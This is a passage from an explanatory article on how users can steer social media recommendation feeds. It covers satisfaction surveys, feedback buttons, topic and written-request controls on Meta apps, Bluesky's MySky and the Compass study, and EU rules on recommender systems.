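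Answering takes very little effort, but few viewers do it. The app shows the question on about 0.5% of views, and viewers answer fewer than 2% of the questions they see. A million views therefore produce fewer than 100 answers, alongside a million records of how long people watched. If a program trains on both together, the answers hardly affect it.

Li and colleagues therefore have the program compute two scores for each video. The main score decides the order of the feed and learns mostly from behaviour. The satisfaction score learns from the answers, using a small set of adjustable numbers that training on behaviour can't overwrite. Whenever someone was satisfied with video A and dissatisfied with video B, training tries to reduce

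penalty = −log(1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)))

where s is the satisfaction score. If A has a score of 1.0 and B has 1.5, the penalty is 0.97. Swapping the two scores lowers it to 0.47. The main score takes in what the satisfaction part has learned, and another term in the training pushes it to put A above B as well. The engineers adapted that term from a method for training language models on people's choices between answers.

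They tested the system for seven days on 5.1% of the platform's traffic, in two settings, against the ranking already in use.

| Measure | Change in setting 1 | Change in setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded to others | +2.18% | +2.05% |

These changes are small, but so are most improvements to a mature recommender. Everything Netflix changed during its 60-day experiment in 2025 raised viewing hours by 0.37%.

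Satisfaction and watch time rose together, so the test doesn't show what the company would do if one rose at the expense of the other. The engineers also compared the questionnaire answers with behaviour. People engaged more than usual with videos they said satisfied them and less with videos they said didn't, so the answers aren't random. But if behaviour is too unreliable to measure satisfaction, as the paper argues, it is also weak evidence that the answers are accurate. The question also covers only one video at a time, so it would miss the regret of someone who was satisfied with each of forty videos but wished they hadn't spent an hour watching them.

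### "Not interested"

Unlike a questionnaire, which goes to people the company picks, a button lets users object when they want to. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) introduced "Show more" and "Show less", which the company later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested". Pressing "Show less" temporarily lowered a post's ranking score, according to a Facebook statement quoted by International Business Times.

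Each press takes a second, but the system has to infer what the user disliked. If somebody presses "Not interested" on a video of a chef shouting at a waiter, the problem could be the shouting, the chef or cooking in general. In the MovieLens study, members' forecasts for one film did not detectably help predict their ratings of others, and a button press may be just as hard to generalise from. Since October 2026, Facebook has asked some users who press either button a follow-up question that they can answer in their own words, as Hutchinson reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026).

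Mozilla tested YouTube's feedback buttons in 2022. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, cite earlier work suggesting that negative feedback has a limited effect on what YouTube recommends. They also describe users who press such buttons repeatedly, or rewatch videos on purpose, without knowing whether either makes a difference.

### Topic lists and written requests

A topic setting lets people state a preference once instead of post by post. Until recently, topics narrower than "sport" or "travel" were hard to offer because ranking systems describe posts with lists of numbers that nobody can read. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained in an essay reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* that language models can now put into words what a cluster of posts with similar numbers is about. Instagram can therefore show people the interests it has inferred and let them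 add or remove some.

Naming a cluster is safer than naming a latent factor, because rotating the axes changes the factors but not which posts are close together. But the name can still miss the reason for someone's interest. In Mosseri's example, a photograph of the actor Colman Domingo's outfit is close to a video by his stylist and to the topic "men's fashion". A fan interested only in Domingo's acting could get a feed full of fashion posts.

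Several large platforms now have controls of this kind.

| Control | How people use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dear Algo (Threads) | Write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" | Lasts three days |
| Your Algo (Threads) | Make the same kind of request privately | Lasts one, three or seven days |
| Your Algorithm (Instagram) | Add or remove topics | Can't ask for more posts from followed accounts |
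| Your Algorithm (Facebook) | Edit topics or write a request | Facebook combines the request with other signals |
| Manage Topics (TikTok) | Move sliders for broad topics, or filter keywords | Topics become rarer but don't disappear |

Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026), a reprinted TechCrunch overview, describes most of these features. Instagram introduced its control for short videos in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026. Bell pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026) that the control still couldn't bring back posts from accounts people followed. Later that month Instagram tested new ways to reach the control, but the tests left out some of users' biggest requests, according to Hutchinson's *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (2026). Mosseri admits in his essay that following an account "quietly stopped working"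 as a way to shape one's feed, and says Instagram is working on requests for particular people.

Typing a request takes more effort than pressing a button, but it can express much more. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) gives the example of wanting fewer posts about a television show you haven't caught up on. People can also repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, explains in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that the app rejects some requests, mostly because they are for something it doesn't allow or recommend, or because it has too few posts on the subject.

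The public version also shows sensitive requests to other users, such as when someone asks Threads for fewer posts about pregnancy after a miscarriage. The private version, released four months later, keeps these requests from the public, but Meta still receives them.

Threads labels the posts it shows because of a request, so users can see that asking for more of something had an effect. When they ask for less, there are no added posts to label. A user could count the posts about the television show that still appear, but wouldn't know how many would have appeared without the request. An independent test would need to compare the account with similar accounts that hadn't made the request.

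### A feed with visible weights

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, which can give users much more control. MySky, a feed by the researchers Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta, shows users the settings that determine its ranking and lets them change those settings. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows one user's panel, where 30% of the posts come from followed accounts, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked, and 25% from popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others.

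MySky then scores each post for how likely the user is to engage with it and for how constructive it is. AT Protocol's *MySky* says that constructive posts show qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity and respect, and that the two scores count equally unless the user changes the weights. If MySky adds the weighted scores, two invented posts might score like this.

| Post | Engagement | Constructiveness | Equal weights | 80% engagement |
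|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic put-down | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Account of a personal experience | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The put-down moves ahead once engagement counts for more than 62.5%. A panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows how each part of the calculation affected a post's position, so users don't have to guess what moving a slider did. They still have to accept the designers' idea of what is constructive or give that score less weight.

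*GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 people were using MySky every day by late August. That figure doesn't show how many of them ever moved a slider, and people who look for a feed like this probably care more about control than most. Stray cites earlier experiments in which feeds that favoured constructive posts reduced hostility between political sides, but these are evidence for the default ranking, not for the value of letting people change it.

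MySky's designers plan to let users describe their ideal feed in words. Bluesky's Attie app uses the language model Claude to build custom feeds without code. It was open only by invitation when it launched in March, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026).

### Why few people use the controls

Barua and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use in-feed buttons, seldom find settings pages, and forget to return to them. On platforms that allow custom feeds, only a small fraction of users build one. A company could reasonably conclude that most people are content with their feeds, or that whatever they dislike isn't worth the time it takes to change the settings.

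Another possible explanation is that people would use the controls if they didn't have to remember them. Barua and colleagues tested this by building Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users write down what they want to see more of, such as surprising science facts, or what they want to avoid. While they scroll, Compass asks whether borderline videos fit the description. If someone dislikes a video after watching several similar ones, it may suggest avoiding that topic. It also occasionally summarizes what they have been watching.

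YouTube's feed learns from behaviour, so Compass turns the user's requests into activity on YouTube. When fewer than 6% of the videos from the past 48 hours match any of those requests, it searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. If YouTube is slow to respond, Compass adds matching videos directly to the feed. It also removes unwanted videos before the user reaches them.

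Fifteen people took part in a ten-day study, with up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used Compass. The other seven used a version with a settings page but no prompts. This version adjusted the feed when they first entered a preference, and after that only when they pressed a button.

| Average per person | Compass | Settings page |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
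| Share of feed matching what they asked for | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

The seven people with the settings page made one change between them, and one of them forgot the system existed. Both groups had created a similar number of preferences, so the difference in later changes probably came more from the prompts than from how much people cared. This weakens the argument that people who rarely use their settings are content with them.

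The watch times also suggest that people meant what they asked for. By a rough calculation from the averages, Compass users watched matching videos for about one and a half times as long as other videos. If they had asked for science facts only to seem serious, we would expect them to skip those videos.

Compass both prompted people and kept adjusting their feeds automatically, so the study can't separate the two effects. Barua and colleagues attribute the better match largely to the automatic adjustments. The amount of unwanted content people saw did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising because both versions filtered it out. Compass users felt more in control, but their higher ratings for purposeful scrolling and time well spent could have been due to chance. The participants were mostly young, came through the researchers' personal contacts and received $80 each, so they may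 have put up with questions that other people would switch off.

Another objection is that a feed built from instructions would be dull. Mosseri argues that recommendations show people things they wouldn't have thought to look for, and that the big apps would matter far less without them. Compass's feeds were about as varied as the others, although a study of 15 people could have detected only a large difference. One participant, whose behaviour had kept their feed mostly classic rock, asked for electronic music production and began to get that too.

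### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, asks why last month's behaviour should count for more than what a person asks for today. In Trattner's example, someone reads about an illness for two weeks because a friend is being tested for it, and the feed keeps returning to the illness after the friend turns out to be well. It is harder to decide between a request and behaviour when the behaviour comes later.

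Suppose Nadia asks a video app on 1 May to stop recommending disaster videos for 30 days. On 10 May an earthquake hits the city where her brother lives, and she searches for news and watches fifteen videos about it. The next day she hears that he is safe. The app could follow any of three rules.

| Rule | What the app does from 11 May | When this is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Latest signal wins | Recommends disaster videos again | She only wanted to know about her brother |
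| Instruction wins until withdrawn | Keeps them out until 31 May, unless she changes the request | She now wants to follow the rescue work |
| Ask again | Asks whether she still wants the pause | She ignores the question |

Which rule is best depends on how likely Nadia is to have changed her mind and how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the chance that she now wants the videos, a the harm of showing them if she doesn't, and b the harm of keeping them out if she does. Asking has a small cost c, and r is the chance that she answers. If the app keeps the pause whenever she doesn't answer, the expected costs are

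latest signal wins: (1 − p) × a

instruction wins: p × b

ask again: c + (1 − r) × p × b

With invented values of 0.4 for p, 10 for a, 5 for b and 0.5 for c, the expected loss is 6 from following the latest signal and 2 from keeping the instruction. The expected loss from asking is 1.5 if the user has a 50% chance of answering, but 2.46 if the chance is 2%, which is close to the upper limit of response rates for Kuaishou's questionnaires. In this example, asking is better than keeping the instruction only if the chance of an answer is above 25%. Someone who has already given an instruction may well be more willing to answer a question about it.

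The best argument for putting the user's instruction first is that b is usually small. Trattner points out that pausing recommendations about disasters needn't stop anyone from finding a newspaper's coverage through search. Nadia can still look up the rescue work or end the pause. But if the app brings the videos back against her wishes, she has to see them before she can object again.

The argument is weaker for vague requests with no end date. If she said "less football" two years ago and now watches every match, the old request is probably out of date. Trattner would let "show less" adapt to later behaviour, as long as the platform makes this clear. An explicit pause or removal would last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changed it. Platforms would also have to let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and explain what will replace it.

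Current controls don't clearly follow any one of these rules. Facebook combines written requests with other signals, so users can't tell when their behaviour will outweigh what they wrote. On Threads, a request expires after a few days, but Hayes says engaging with a lot of the requested posts "should teach the main algo" to keep showing them. A person who asks for basketball during one weekend's games could therefore still be seeing basketball posts in the summer. That may be convenient, but Threads would be extending a temporary request without asking the user.

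### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people some choice over recommender systems, though less than Trattner proposes. Article 27 requires the platforms it covers to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, it must give users direct access to the setting that switches between them. Under Article 38, very large platforms and search engines must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, which broadly means using personal data to predict someone's interests.

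Article 38 would let Nadia turn off profiling, but she would lose the cooking videos she likes as well as the disaster videos. Neither article requires a platform to offer a full reset, and the right to a feed without profiling does not include a right to correct one mistaken inference.

In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. It ordered Meta to give Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands an accessible feed without profiling, and to preserve their choice of that feed when they reopened the apps.

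The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further than the two articles by recommending complete and permanent resets, and feedback controls with quick, direct and lasting effects. Platforms don't have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission uses them to assess whether platforms meet their duty to protect children. The Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law that may cover unfair personalisation, was still in preparation in November 2026.

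Trattner wants any new rules to come with enforcement of the existing ones and with tests that follow a correction over time. An auditor could pause a topic on a set of test accounts, have them watch one related video, and record whether the topic returns before the pause ends. To test "show less", the auditor would compare how often the topic appears on accounts that made the request and on similar accounts that never did. These tests would show whether the controls work for people who use them, but everyone else would still depend on the platform's default settings.
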